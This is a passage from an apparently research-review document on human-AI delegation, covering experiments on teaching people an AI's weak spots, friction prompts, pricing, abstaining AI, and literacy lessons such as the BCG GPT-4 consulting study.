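General facts about AI may be too vague to settle whether a particular task suits a particular system. A more direct approach is to find out where the system fails and teach people to recognize those cases. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, built such a course on a simple theory of learning. When people meet a new case, they think of similar ones they have seen and do what worked then. A good course therefore needs a few examples whose lessons spread to the right cases. Their method chooses them as follows:

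1. Take a set of questions with known answers and work out, for each one, whether the person or the AI is more likely to get it right.
2. Consider each question as a possible example, together with a neighborhood of similar questions for which the same choice is best.
3. Pick the example that would most improve results if the learner applied its lesson throughout that neighborhood.
4. Repeat, taking into account what the earlier examples already cover.

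Mozannar and colleagues prove that picking the best example at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size, which this method does not always find. The proof assumes that learners never apply a lesson to questions where it is wrong. For simulated learners who followed the theory perfectly, four examples raised accuracy at sorting pictures from 91.0% to 96.3%.

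Real people learned much less reliably. The researchers recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. Workers could press a button to let the AI answer instead, but those who had taken a course did not see its answer. The researchers divided the questions into eleven topics, such as plants, movies and politics, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

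Fifty workers took the new course, which had nine examples. For each one, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and looked at two contrasting questions and some words typical of similar questions. They then wrote down a rule. One accurate rule was "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." After the course, they worked through 15 new questions without feedback, with their rules still on the screen. The AI would get seven right and eight wrong, so this is one of the few tests of delegation judgement with many tasks that people should have kept for themselves.

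Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often people delegated each kind of question, but their averages allow an estimate. The AI alone scored 46.7 out of 100, or seven of 15 questions, so each of its answers evidently earned full marks or none. Workers who took the course delegated 55.2% of the questions and scored 50.7 on those, so they must have delegated about 8.3 questions each, of which the AI got about 4.2 right and 4.1 wrong. The same calculation works for a second group of 50 workers, whose course was built with an older method. It highlighted the most important words in each example but did not describe the neighborhood around the example.

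| | New course | New course, accurate rules only | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable questions delegated | 60% | 61% | 47% |
| Unsuitable questions delegated | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| d′ | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

Even the workers who had written accurate rules scored far below Ana's d′ of 1.68. If they had applied their rules every time, they would have delegated nearly all the suitable questions and almost none of the unsuitable ones, at least on the nine topics the course covered.

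The course therefore failed at two points. Of the 50 workers who took it, only 25 wrote accurate rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians, and the remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. The workers who wrote accurate rules often ignored them, even with the rules in front of them. They scored higher overall than the rest, 62.8 against 53.5, but more attentive people would probably write better rules and answer more questions correctly even if the rules didn't help.

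Some results do favor the new course. Only 14 of the 50 workers taught with the older method wrote accurate rules. People who took the new course scored 58.2 overall, against 52.9 for those taught with the older method. On the questions they answered themselves, the scores were 67.6 and 56.9. Both groups had practiced on nine questions, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the course helped people recognize when to answer for themselves but not when to let the AI answer.

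The experiment lacked the comparison needed to support that conclusion. The third group of 50 took no course but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so they were making an adoption decision. They scored 57.6, almost the same as the people who took the new course and had to choose without seeing the AI's answer. No group made that choice without a course, so the experiment can't show how much the course improved people's ability to tell which questions to keep. The researchers also did not measure how well people did when they answered everything themselves. People who took the course scored 17 points more on the questions they kept than on those they delegated, so they might have done better without the AI.

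### Giving people the rule

If half of the learners can't work out the rule, a course can state it for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated that step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They recorded how 25 people did a task with and without an AI. A program then looked for groups of similar cases in which people would do better to rely on the AI where they usually ignored it, or the reverse.

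A language model saw 15 cases from inside each group and five from outside, then described the group. The program searched for cases that the description fitted badly, and the model revised it. In one example, the model described a group of road photos as showing highways at night in various weather. This description left out that the roads were empty. After seeing a busy city street from outside the group and other counterexamples, the model changed the description to a clear and uncongested highway at night.

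Learners tried a case from each group and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They also read the rule and how often people and the AI succeeded on such cases, and they could browse other examples. At the end, they repeated any lesson in which they had given a wrong answer.

The researchers tested the course on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In the first, people had to say whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

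| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with AI, no course | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after the course | 82.6 | 74.4 |

On the traffic lights, people who took the course and worked with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, a result that research on people and AI seldom finds. They were also significantly more accurate than the group without a course (p = 0.04 after correction for several comparisons) and took less time per photo, 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8. A simpler course, which used another method to find the groups of photos and gave no descriptions of them, brought accuracy to 80.4%, not significantly better than no course. Participants in every group had received a summary of the AI's strengths, including its 62% accuracy on photos with one to four traffic lights, so the course helped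 beyond what that summary provided.

The course made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons: the AI was so much better than the people that there was little to gain from choosing between them, and its explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already alerted people to doubtful answers.

Both tasks measured the adoption decision, because people could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. In the traffic light task, they also saw the AI's confidence and a box around what it had identified as a traffic light. Someone who had learned that the AI does poorly on certain photos could check its answers on those photos more carefully, without having to decide in advance whether it was worth asking. The course might also help people decide whether to ask, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would.

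Teaching a system's weak spots also works only if people can describe them. For their earlier course, Mozannar and colleagues first examined a real question-answering model and found only a few small areas where it did unusually badly. That was one reason they built an artificial AI that failed on whole topics. Current models may be no easier to describe, since a rule such as "bad at plants" would not capture the isolated failures that Kelly and colleagues found.

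### Letting people write rules in advance

People can also work out for themselves where to trust an AI, if they can try it on enough cases. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked online workers to do this for content moderation. The workers searched a large pool of comments by keyword and saw which ones an AI model classified as toxic. They then wrote rules of the form "if a comment contains this word and the model calls it toxic, report it." The system would leave all other comments alone.

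Such a rule applies one delegation decision to thousands of comments, so it resembles a personal policy, such as never giving a chatbot photos of receipts, more than a choice made for each task. The workers received no lesson about the model's strengths. They also had no answer key, so they had to judge for themselves whether a comment was toxic.

The researchers recruited 240 people and excluded six who did badly on a simple check. Half worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data, and half with comments from Reddit, where the model did much worse. Within each half, one group wrote manual rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word, without using the model. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

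On both sites, the rules made the model's reports more precise than when it classified every comment. This alone doesn't show that people had learned where the model was reliable, because most of the words they picked were insults and obscenities, and comments containing those are more likely to be toxic anyway. A more informative result is that on Wikipedia, combining rules with the model worked better than manual rules, so the model contributed something. For instance, it could detect whether "you" introduced a personal attack or an ordinary remark.

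On Reddit, the model brought no such advantage. It would often have been best to leave the model out and report every comment with certain words, but the people writing rules for the model could not do that. Some workers saw a list of the words that the model relied on most, and they wrote rules faster by copying from it. The list seems to have misled them on Reddit, where their complete sets of rules were less precise than the manual ones. It included a common swear word that is a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but often harmless on Reddit.

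Real moderators had already made the broader decision not to use the model. Lai and colleagues mention that they once set a version of it to report comments on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless ones. The moderators didn't need a course to decide this, because they had seen the results on a forum they knew well and had to deal with the false alarms themselves.

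### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Instead of taking a course, people could receive the relevant facts when they make each decision. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 240 people, who classified others by income and could delegate any case to an AI. One group got no extra information. A second saw how incomes were distributed among people with a given characteristic, such as an occupation. A third saw how accurate the AI was for people with that characteristic, and a fourth saw both.

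Only the group with both kinds of information did significantly better. Suppose the AI is right about 70% of farmers. Someone who knows only that can't tell whether to delegate, because she doesn't know how often she would be right herself. If she also learns that 90% of farmers earn less than the threshold, she can see that answering "below" every time would be more accurate than the AI.

The information about incomes might also have helped people give better answers, whether or not they chose better cases to keep. But it did not significantly improve results on its own, so it seems to have been most useful when combined with the facts about the AI.

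Facts about incomes made people delegate less, and facts about the AI made them delegate more, but neither alone significantly improved the results.

In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) looked more closely at the beliefs behind such choices. The task, the four groups and the number of participants match the earlier study's, so the two may share data and should not count as independent confirmation. Participants rated their own ability and the AI's, first in general and then for each case. They tended to rate the AI higher on particular cases than they had in general. Information about the AI's accuracy removed this optimism.

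People's general opinions of themselves were harder to shift. These opinions continued to influence judgements about individual cases, even when participants had directly relevant information. Gaps between people's general beliefs and their judgements of a case also affected what they delegated more than they affected the results. Spitzer and Holstein therefore doubt that making AI more transparent is enough to improve decisions. A lesson about AI alone may not be enough either, since people also have to judge their own abilities. Pinski's lesson did cover human weaknesses, but only those of people in general, so a worker could not learn from it which dog breeds she confuses.

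### Will the lesson last, and will it carry over?

A useful course has to help people with tasks it did not cover and keep helping them well after it ends. The experiments provide little evidence that courses do either.

| Study | Decision measured | Were some tasks better kept? | Were the test cases new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinski and colleagues | Delegation | Not by design | Yes |
| Mozannar and colleagues, passages | Delegation | Yes, 8 of 15 | Yes, mostly on topics from the course |
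| Mozannar and colleagues, traffic lights and exams | Adoption | Yes, but people could see the AI's answer | Same kinds of case as in the course |
| Lai and colleagues | Delegation, by rules set in advance | Yes | No, the same pool of comments |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Delegation | Probably, as the AI's accuracy varied | No course to carry over |

None of these experiments tested people again after days or weeks. In two of them, people didn't need to remember anything, because workers who answered questions about passages could read their own rules on the screen and participants in the income study had the information in front of them. Forgetting therefore can't explain why so many of the rules went unused, and after a delay people would probably have used them even less.

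The passages gave a small test of transfer, because two of the eleven topics did not appear in the course. People scored 43.0 when they delegated questions on those topics, compared with 51.4 on the topics they had studied. There were so few questions on the new topics that the difference could easily be chance. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, since knowing that an AI is bad at questions about plants gives no grounds for predicting how well it will answer questions about video games.

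These courses look most practical for people who do one kind of task many times with the same AI. A company that sorts thousands of insurance claims could collect the correct answers, record how well its staff do without the AI, and identify the types of claim that staff should handle themselves. It would have to repeat this work whenever it changed the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, a lease and a birthday speech in one afternoon has no such records, and no course could cover every kind of question she might ask.

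All these lessons were also about accuracy. They taught people when an AI was likely to be right, or more likely to be right than they were. None covered how long an answer takes to check, what a client has forbidden, or which skills a person still needs to practice. Some of these may be easier to teach, because they don't depend on predicting an AI's mistakes.

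## Can the design of the tool prompt people to do a task themselves?

A small change to a tool can make people ask AI for help less often, but the experiments so far do not show that it helps them tell which tasks they should do themselves. A course is meant to teach people to choose better wherever they are working. A prompt built into a tool doesn't require them to learn anything, but it may work only while it is on the screen, and a company that adds one to its own chatbot can't add it to the chatbot on an employee's phone.

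Most of these prompts are a form of *friction*, a deliberate extra step or reminder between a user and the AI's help.

### A second button

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested one such design with 100 people in the United States. Participants took a quiz with five multiple-choice questions in each of four subjects, then answered ten more in each. On these later questions, they could press a button to highlight the answer a language model had picked. Pressing it was a decision to delegate, because they had not yet seen the model's answer, but a mild one, because they still had to choose an answer themselves.

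For 47 people, there was only this button. The other 53 sometimes had to press a second one. If they had outscored the model on a subject in the quiz, pressing the first button on that subject brought up a message asking whether they really wanted to see the prediction. It compared the model's average score with their own estimated score, for instance 3 out of 10 against 4 out of 10, and they had to click again to continue. (The formula printed in the paper reverses this comparison, but the paper's text and example screen do not.)

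The researchers used an old OpenAI model and lowered its accuracy further in foreign policy and computer science. The table shows the model's accuracy, how many people qualified for the second button, and how well each group did with whatever help they chose.

| Subject | AI's accuracy | Qualified for second button | Accuracy, one-button group | Accuracy, second-button group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
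| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 of 53 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | about 30% | 49 of 53 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 of 53 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | about 90% | 0 of 53 | 67% | 67% |

People in the second-button group opened significantly fewer of the AI's answers in all four subjects, but their accuracy did not change significantly in any of them. In mathematics, where people did far better than the AI, they lost little by asking it less. The groups were small, so the margin of error on each difference in accuracy is 11 to 15 percentage points, and the button could have noticeably raised or lowered accuracy without the experiment detecting it.

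A drop in use also doesn't show that people chose better. Suppose the AI is good at biology but weak at mathematics, and people with one button open 60% of its answers in both. If the second button lowers this to 30% in mathematics and 50% in biology, d′ rises from 0 to about 0.52, because people now use the AI more in biology than in mathematics. If it lowers both to 40%, d′ stays at 0. Collins and colleagues tested whether use fell in each subject, but not whether it fell further where the AI was weak.

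Within the second-button group, people who qualified for the message on a subject opened fewer answers than people who did not. Collins and colleagues point out that the people who qualified had outscored the AI, so they may have wanted less help anyway. Some had also qualified by luck. Two correct answers out of five were enough to outscore the AI in mathematics or foreign policy, and someone who guesses among four options has a 37% chance of getting at least two right.

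The experiment can't show whether people responded to the comparison of scores or to the nuisance of clicking twice, because no group got one without the other. One participant called the message "a major factor" in deciding not to look. A single notice at the start might work as well if the information made the difference, but if the extra click did, the effect would probably end once the button was removed.

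### Less use where nobody saw the button

Nobody outscored the AI on the biology quiz, so nobody saw the second button in biology. The second-button group still opened fewer of the AI's biology answers than the other group did. This is *spillover*, a change in AI use on tasks that an intervention did not target. Here the change was in the wrong direction, because both groups scored 67% in biology, while copying the AI every time would have given a score of about 90%.

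Collins and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have read that the AI was weak in mathematics and concluded that it was weak at everything. Or they may have become more confident in general after learning that they had beaten the AI in one subject.

At the end of the study, participants estimated how many of 100 questions in each subject the AI would get right, and how many they would get right alone. In biology, the second-button group estimated 55 for the AI and 48 for themselves, while the one-button group estimated 60 and 40. In every subject, the second-button group's estimates were lower for the AI and higher for themselves than the one-button group's. This pattern fits both explanations, but each difference on its own is small enough to be chance.

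Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If people had generalized about the AI, the designer could tell them how good it is at biology. If they had become too sure of themselves, they would need to see their own biology score. A message comparing their score with the AI's would do both, but it would have to appear in subjects where the AI is better as well as those where it is worse.

But people may not remember such a message accurately. The second-button group estimated that the AI would get 57 of 100 mathematics questions right, although anyone in the group who qualified and pressed the first button could read that it got about 3 in 10 right.

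This kind of spillover could also sustain itself. After each question, participants learned whether their own answer was right, but they learned whether the AI was right only if they had opened its answer. Someone who stops asking the AI about biology therefore gets no evidence that she should start again.

### After the prompt has gone

Collins and colleagues kept the second button until the end of the study, so they did not test whether people had formed a habit. Researchers could test this by giving half of the participants the button for a few weeks, removing it, and recording what everyone delegates afterwards. If the people who had the button still kept more of the unsuitable tasks and delegated as many suitable ones as everyone else, they would have learned something about which tasks to keep. If their use of AI returned to normal, the button had worked only as a reminder. If they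 still used AI less for everything, the spillover had continued after the button was removed.

*Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a writing tool that releases AI features gradually as a person engages with the task, instead of after a fixed time. The study also includes a task that participants did without AI. Such a task can measure what people learned from working on the material, but not whether they would abstain from using AI without the tool's prompt, because the AI is removed along with the prompt.

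Some users will not put up with friction long enough to form a habit. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), designers tried versions of an AI tool that made its ideas slower to arrive or harder to interpret. One participant, who had copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, rejected the friction outright. *Drag or Traction* concludes that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. That is plausible, but people who distrust friction could be right that it wastes their time. A few designers' reactions to AI ideas also reveal little about other work.

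Friction can also backfire if it makes the task itself feel like more effort. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) let people choose from a menu of investments or leave the choice to someone else. When people had to consider the choice, they became more willing to give it up. The experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests that a designer should make it harder to ask for help, not harder to work alone. A screen that made people reflect at length on a task before starting it might lead some of them to delegate it.

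Several writing tools make requests take more effort. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that designers have made short prompts slower to submit so that writers contribute more of their own material first. This could discourage someone from typing "write my essay," but it would equally slow down a short request that is well suited to AI.

### Prices and instructions

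Charging for AI is another way to make people think before they ask. *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Wang and Lee, 2026) studied what happened when the image generator Midjourney ended its free trial. The study analyzed more than 1.8 million prompts from Midjourney and another image generator, BlueWillow, comparing changes over time between groups.

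In Wang and Lee's study, people guided the image generator more closely once use cost money. They wrote more precise prompts and relied less on generating random variations in the hope of a good one. They also experimented more as they searched, and the change helped them reach images they were satisfied with. The effect came from a real price, not from a display of what use cost. The study measured how people divided the work with the AI once they were using it, so it doesn't show whether anyone drew a picture by hand instead or chose more suitable tasks.

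In principle, a small charge or delay on every request could improve delegation decisions, because it should first discourage the requests that save the least. But this works only if people know which requests those are. In the chatbot experiments by Yu and colleagues, people greatly overestimated the time AI would save. A ten-second delay would have cancelled the average saving, yet people would still have expected to save 46 seconds. A delay long enough to deter them would also have deterred them from using AI on some tasks where it did save time.

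Telling people how much to use AI may have less effect than designers expect. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria et al., 2026), 73 students did 16 small jobs in a web application, such as writing a post or deleting a user's account. One group worked by hand. A second could also ask a chat assistant to do any of the jobs, and a third had the same assistant and instructions to rely on it as much as possible.

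The instruction raised use of the assistant only modestly, and some students in the third group hardly used it. About half of the variation in use came from differences between people. Dizon and colleagues suspect these differences reflect a lasting tendency to trust machines, though they did not measure trust. The instruction encouraged people to use AI, and the researchers did not test an instruction to use it less.

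The students did not keep the riskier jobs for themselves either. They sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update, and the differences between kinds of job were not statistically significant. Message counts can't show whether students worded their requests more carefully when a mistake would destroy data. The study also had no tasks clearly unsuitable for AI. The researchers told students that the assistant could do all the jobs, and average times did not differ significantly between the three groups. The study therefore can't show whether the instruction affected how well students told suitable tasks from unsuitable ones. Dizon and colleagues recommend building previews and confirmation steps into the assistant, because designers can't count on users to hold back from risky requests.

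### Changing how the choice looks

Researchers have also tried changing how people see the decision. Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, let people delegate a task to a human assistant or an AI. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human, even if the AI had done better at the task. When they started with money and lost some for poor performance, they chose the human and the AI at similar rates.

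The reframing therefore removed a bias against AI relative to another helper, but someone deciding whether to do her own tax return is choosing between AI and herself. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that people delegated too little to both human and AI agents, even after learning that the agents performed better. People were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, and the researchers conclude that they mainly wanted to keep control. A reframing that makes AI as attractive as a human helper might not change that wish.

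The evidence on losses is also mixed. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment on whether people's dislike of losses could reduce their distrust of algorithms, and concludes that "the opposite seems to be true." Even if loss framing reliably increases AI use, it would improve decisions only where people had been using AI too little.

Telling people about an AI's values has reduced their reliance on it, although the experiment measured whether they adopted its suggestions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each, such as one about a favorite food or one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested the next few words as they typed, whether or not they wanted suggestions. Some participants had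 first seen a chart of the AI's answers to a survey on topics such as family, work and religion.

The AI supplied 23.8% of the finished text for people who saw the chart first, compared with 36.4% for people who saw no chart. Two other versions, in which people answered the survey themselves before seeing the AI's answers, did not significantly reduce the AI's share. The statistical test seems to have treated each person's two texts as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

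People who saw the chart first did not accept a significantly smaller share of the suggestions, so the drop may have come partly from people writing more themselves or editing the suggestions they accepted. Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the values in the chart, so the chart may have made people want to put more of themselves into their writing without making them better at recognizing which suggestions conflicted with their values.

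Before people delegate, it might help to give them more specific information about an AI's values, such as how it usually chooses in the problem at hand. In a laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict an AI's choices in problems with no single right answer, such as whether to take a larger payment or an earlier one. Participants expected the AI to choose much more like a typical person than it did, and their predictions closely followed their own preferences. According to the study's model, people who make this mistake can end up worse off than if they had no AI, because they let it make choices they would not want. Showing them the AI's usual choices could correct the mistake, but the experiment measured people's predictions and did not test this remedy.

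### Letting the system decide

A tool can also make the delegation decision for the user. With *routing*, a system assigns each task to a person or to AI. Alternatively, people can ask the AI anything, but it abstains when it is unlikely to help.

When accuracy is what matters, there is a strong case for letting the AI decide which tasks to pass to a person. The image program that Fügener and colleagues tested chose which photos to pass on much better than people did. This approach also requires no training course, and a company that installs a better AI can update one set of rules instead of retraining all its staff. But an AI whose confidence is less reliable than that program's would keep some tasks it should pass to a person.

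An AI that abstains can also change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. For about half of them, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The others always got advice, and everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

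About a quarter of the participants rated their own financial skills highly and were counted as experts. On the last two decisions, experts who had seen the AI abstain accepted 53.3% of its recommendations, while experts who had always received advice accepted 38.2%. People who rated themselves lower accepted slightly less advice after the AI had abstained (68.1% against 73.4%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

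The AI's abstentions seem to have kept experts from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% later, while acceptance held up among those who had seen the AI abstain. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because experts found the decisions less of a burden when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that mental effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference. The groups also differed in the advice they received, since in place of the two abstentions, the other participants were sometimes advised to switch from one good option to another.

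All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether people would also accept more bad advice from an AI that sometimes abstains. It also didn't measure how well people judge what to delegate. Participants had to answer first, and the researchers chose at random which advice to withhold, so participants could not have learned which questions the AI was bad at. The effect lasted for two decisions after the abstentions stopped, but this was only minutes later, and participants did not know that anything had changed.

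People who let a system decide which tasks to delegate get little practice at deciding for themselves. If a router at work sends every difficult claim to a human, the staff may never learn what makes those claims difficult, and they won't have the router's help when they use an ordinary chatbot at home. An AI that abstains could teach them something by giving a reason, such as that a photo is too blurred to read, whereas a message like "No advice available" gives them nothing to apply to the next task.

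An AI that abstains only after reading a request also acts too late to prevent some of the harm. The person has already spent time writing the request and may have disclosed a client's private file. Other reasons for doing a task oneself may not appear in the request. A system that receives fourteen photos of receipts can estimate whether it will read them correctly, but not how quickly the person who sent them could add them up. When a parent asks for a bedtime story, the system can't tell whether the parent would have enjoyed making one up.

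Someone who knows why people should do a task themselves can design the tool in advance to prompt them to do it, as a school can when its pupils need practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in high school mathematics in which access to ordinary ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, but it did not lower exam grades. The tutor's designers had decided beforehand that students should do the work themselves, so neither the students nor the AI had to make that decision for each problem.

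## Which interventions failed, and why?

Short lessons about AI have failed to stop people from relying on it when it is wrong. In the best-known case, management consultants whose lesson warned them that GPT-4 is weak at a certain kind of problem did no better on such a problem than colleagues who had GPT-4 without the lesson. The most likely explanation is that these lessons change how much people rely on AI but not how well they judge when to rely on it, though the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The experiments also mostly measured what people did with an AI's answer rather than whether they delegated the task. Experiments in which people choose between their own memory and a reminder come closer to measuring delegation, and one kind of training has recently worked in that setting.

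### A case chosen to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an experiment that Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, ran with 758 of its consultants in 2023. Taking part in good faith counted towards the consultants' annual bonuses, and BCG told supervisors which consultants had finished in the top 20%.

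About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe through 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4. The other 373 got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. In the case, the chief executive of a fictional company, Kleding, can invest in only one of its three brands, Man, Woman and Kids, to increase revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a memo recommending a brand and suggesting ways to improve it. The spreadsheet alone seemed to favor one brand, but details in the interviews pointed to a different one.

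The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a lesson.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the memo, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

In the two AI groups combined, 65% of people were right, 19 percentage points below the group without AI. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the memos written with GPT-4 as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommended brand was wrong. A manager reading those memos would therefore have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

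Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the lesson an overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to an AI), but it covered more than that. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, describes a lesson of about 30 minutes that explained good practice, showed an example, and let the consultants try GPT-4 on a similar case they had just solved without it. Those who were about to get the Kleding case also saw GPT-4 fail at reasoning, and their lesson included a warning against relying on it heavily for such problems.

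The share of right answers was 10.6 points lower among consultants who took the lesson than among those who had GPT-4 alone, a result Candelon and colleagues describe as "considerably worse". However, the lesson's effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 22-point drop to a 1-point gain, and the p-value is between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on the analysis, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The data therefore make a large benefit very unlikely, but they don't establish that the lesson did harm. The evidence is much stronger that consultants who took the lesson did worse than those without AI and finished sooner than those who had GPT-4 alone.

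The consultants could have solved the case without GPT-4, but BCG strongly encouraged them to use it, and 97.6% of those with access, across both halves of the experiment, did so at least once. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about who would have abstained if the choice had been entirely their own. Each consultant also received only one kind of task, so nobody could use GPT-4 for the shoe task and do the Kleding case themselves. The scores mostly reflect how well people judged GPT-4's answer, which is the adoption decision.

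Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful result rests on a single case. It may partly reflect details of that case, such as how well GPT-4 could argue for the wrong brand. Many participants told the researchers they found its reasoning very convincing. The study also used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer systems have surpassed, so the result is not a reliable guide to which business problems AI gets wrong now.

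### A text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a written lesson, about four minutes long, on final-year high school pupils in Estonia. The lesson explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and showed screenshots of failures, such as a botched logic problem and an Estonian statesman described as a wrestler. It also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong and that a string of good answers doesn't guarantee the next one. A control group read only the opening, which described what ChatGPT is good for.

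The pupils then did eight math puzzles designed for seventh and eighth graders. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. One puzzle was about four girls aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, and ChatGPT's wrong solution at one point listed one of them as 6. The pupils decided whether to use each solution, and if they rejected it, they chose from four other answers.

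Overall, pupils adopted wrong advice 52.1% of the time. The two groups compare as follows, with d′ calculated from the other two rows:

| | Full lesson | Opening only |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ignored correct advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how much wrong advice they adopted, but they did in how much correct advice they ignored (p = 0.025). On these figures, the pupils who read the full lesson were worse at telling good advice from bad.

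However, only 36 pupils took part, 19 in one group and 17 in the other. The results are compatible with the lesson cutting the adoption of wrong advice by as much as 27 percentage points or raising it by as much as 13, so this null result can't show that the lesson was useless. If the true effect were the 7-point drop that Puppart and Aru observed, they would have needed about 250 pupils in each group for a good chance of detecting it. The evidence for an increase in ignored correct advice is stronger, but that increase could be as small as 2 points or as large as 33.

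Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who had read the full lesson in under 30 seconds, but mention no such rule for the control group. If careless readers are also careless with puzzles, excluding them would have made the lesson look more effective than it was.

The test gave pupils little opportunity to use what they had read. The lesson recommended wording a question well and putting it to ChatGPT several times, but the pupils couldn't do either because they had only a screenshot. They could look for flaws in the reasoning it showed, as the lesson also suggested, but they found the puzzles hard. In the 69 cases where they rejected wrong advice, they found the right answer only 22 times. Someone who can't solve a puzzle will struggle to judge a confident solution to it, even if she knows a lot about language models. And because every pupil saw ChatGPT's solution first, the experiment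 measured whether pupils adopted its advice, not whether they would choose to delegate the puzzle to it.

Other short texts have done better. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a brief warning about an AI's weaker performance on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance, and Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied lessons about machine learning. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites that work for the view that AI literacy shapes trust and reliance, but the Estonian pupils show that changing reliance does not always improve it. The 2021 warning had the advantage of singling out particular cases to distrust, while the Estonian text warned about math and logic in general,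 which covered all eight puzzles.

### Choosing between memory and a reminder

*Cognitive offloading* is psychologists' term for using outside aids, such as shopping lists and alarms, to save mental effort. Deciding whether to set a reminder resembles deciding whether to delegate a task to AI, because a person must guess beforehand how well she would do unaided. The reminder decision is simpler in that she needs to know the limits of her own memory but not those of the aid, since a reminder hardly ever gets anything wrong.

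In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) had people drag numbered circles out of a box in order. Some circles first appeared in color for two seconds, and people had to drag these to the side of the box with that color when their turn came. They could either remember the side or immediately move the circle next to it as a reminder. Before each round, they chose between earning 10 points for every colored circle they got right from memory and earning fewer points for each one they got right with reminders.

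The best choice depends on how good a person's memory is. Reminders and memory are worth the same when

points per circle with reminders = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders.

Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders breaks even when reminders earn 6 points. She should use reminders when they earn more than that and her memory when they earn less. If she instead starts choosing reminders at 4 points, she has a bias of 6 − 4 = 2 points towards them.

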